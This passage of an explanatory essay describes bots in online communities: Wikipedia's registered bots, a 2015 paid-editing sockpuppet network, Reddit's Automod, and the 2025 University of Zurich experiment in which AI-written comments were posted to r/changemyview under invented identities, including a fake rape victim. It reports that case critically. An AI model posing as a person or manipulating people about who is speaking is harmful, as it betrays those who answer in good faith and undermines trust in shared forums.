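Wikipedia also depends on bots. Operators have to register them, publish their code and label their accounts, and the community approves them in advance. Bots are far fewer than human editors but make a disproportionate share of the edits, for example by fixing links and reversing vandalism. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG stopped working, people and other tools eventually reversed the vandalism, but more slowly than usual.

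Editors argue with the bots that enforce rules, mostly objecting to the rule rather than the penalty. This suggests that they see the bot as acting for its human owner, which they can do only because they know that it is a bot and who runs it. This reading also fits Makovi's finding that people trusted bots for punishing almost as much as they trusted humans for it.

In 2015, editors of the English Wikipedia uncovered a network of 381 accounts that wrote promotional articles for money while posing as unconnected volunteers. Some of the operators also asked businesses to pay for protecting the articles. Editors blocked the accounts and deleted 210 articles. The operators had used the encyclopedia's reputation without contributing to it, and the volunteer editors gave up time to repair a shared resource, like punishers in a public goods game.

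### The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities, and many use Automod, a bot that applies a community's rules to new posts. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, Automod takes over dull tasks but doesn't necessarily reduce moderators' workload, because they have to keep updating it and answer users it has wrongly banned. Communities have norms for declared bots, but Reddit has no effective way to keep out covert ones.

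On the debate forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and publicly credit any reply that succeeds. The exchange works only if both sides argue in good faith, which takes effort and some willingness to admit error. In April 2025, the moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-written comments there under invented identities to test how persuasive the comments were. One account had posed as a rape victim, and another as a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, and neither the moderators nor the members had agreed to take part in the experiment.

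Many members were angry. The moderators published the names of the accounts involved, complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher and said it would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

The accounts had spread little that a fact-checker could have flagged. They mainly deceived members about who was speaking, and members had offered sympathy and careful answers to people who didn't exist. The experiment measured persuasion, so it can't show whether the discovery made members less generous with each other. A researcher might be able to find out from Reddit's public records by comparing how often members replied to newcomers, credited a stranger's argument or accused someone of being a bot in the months before and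 after the announcement. Similar forums that had no such scandal could serve as a control.
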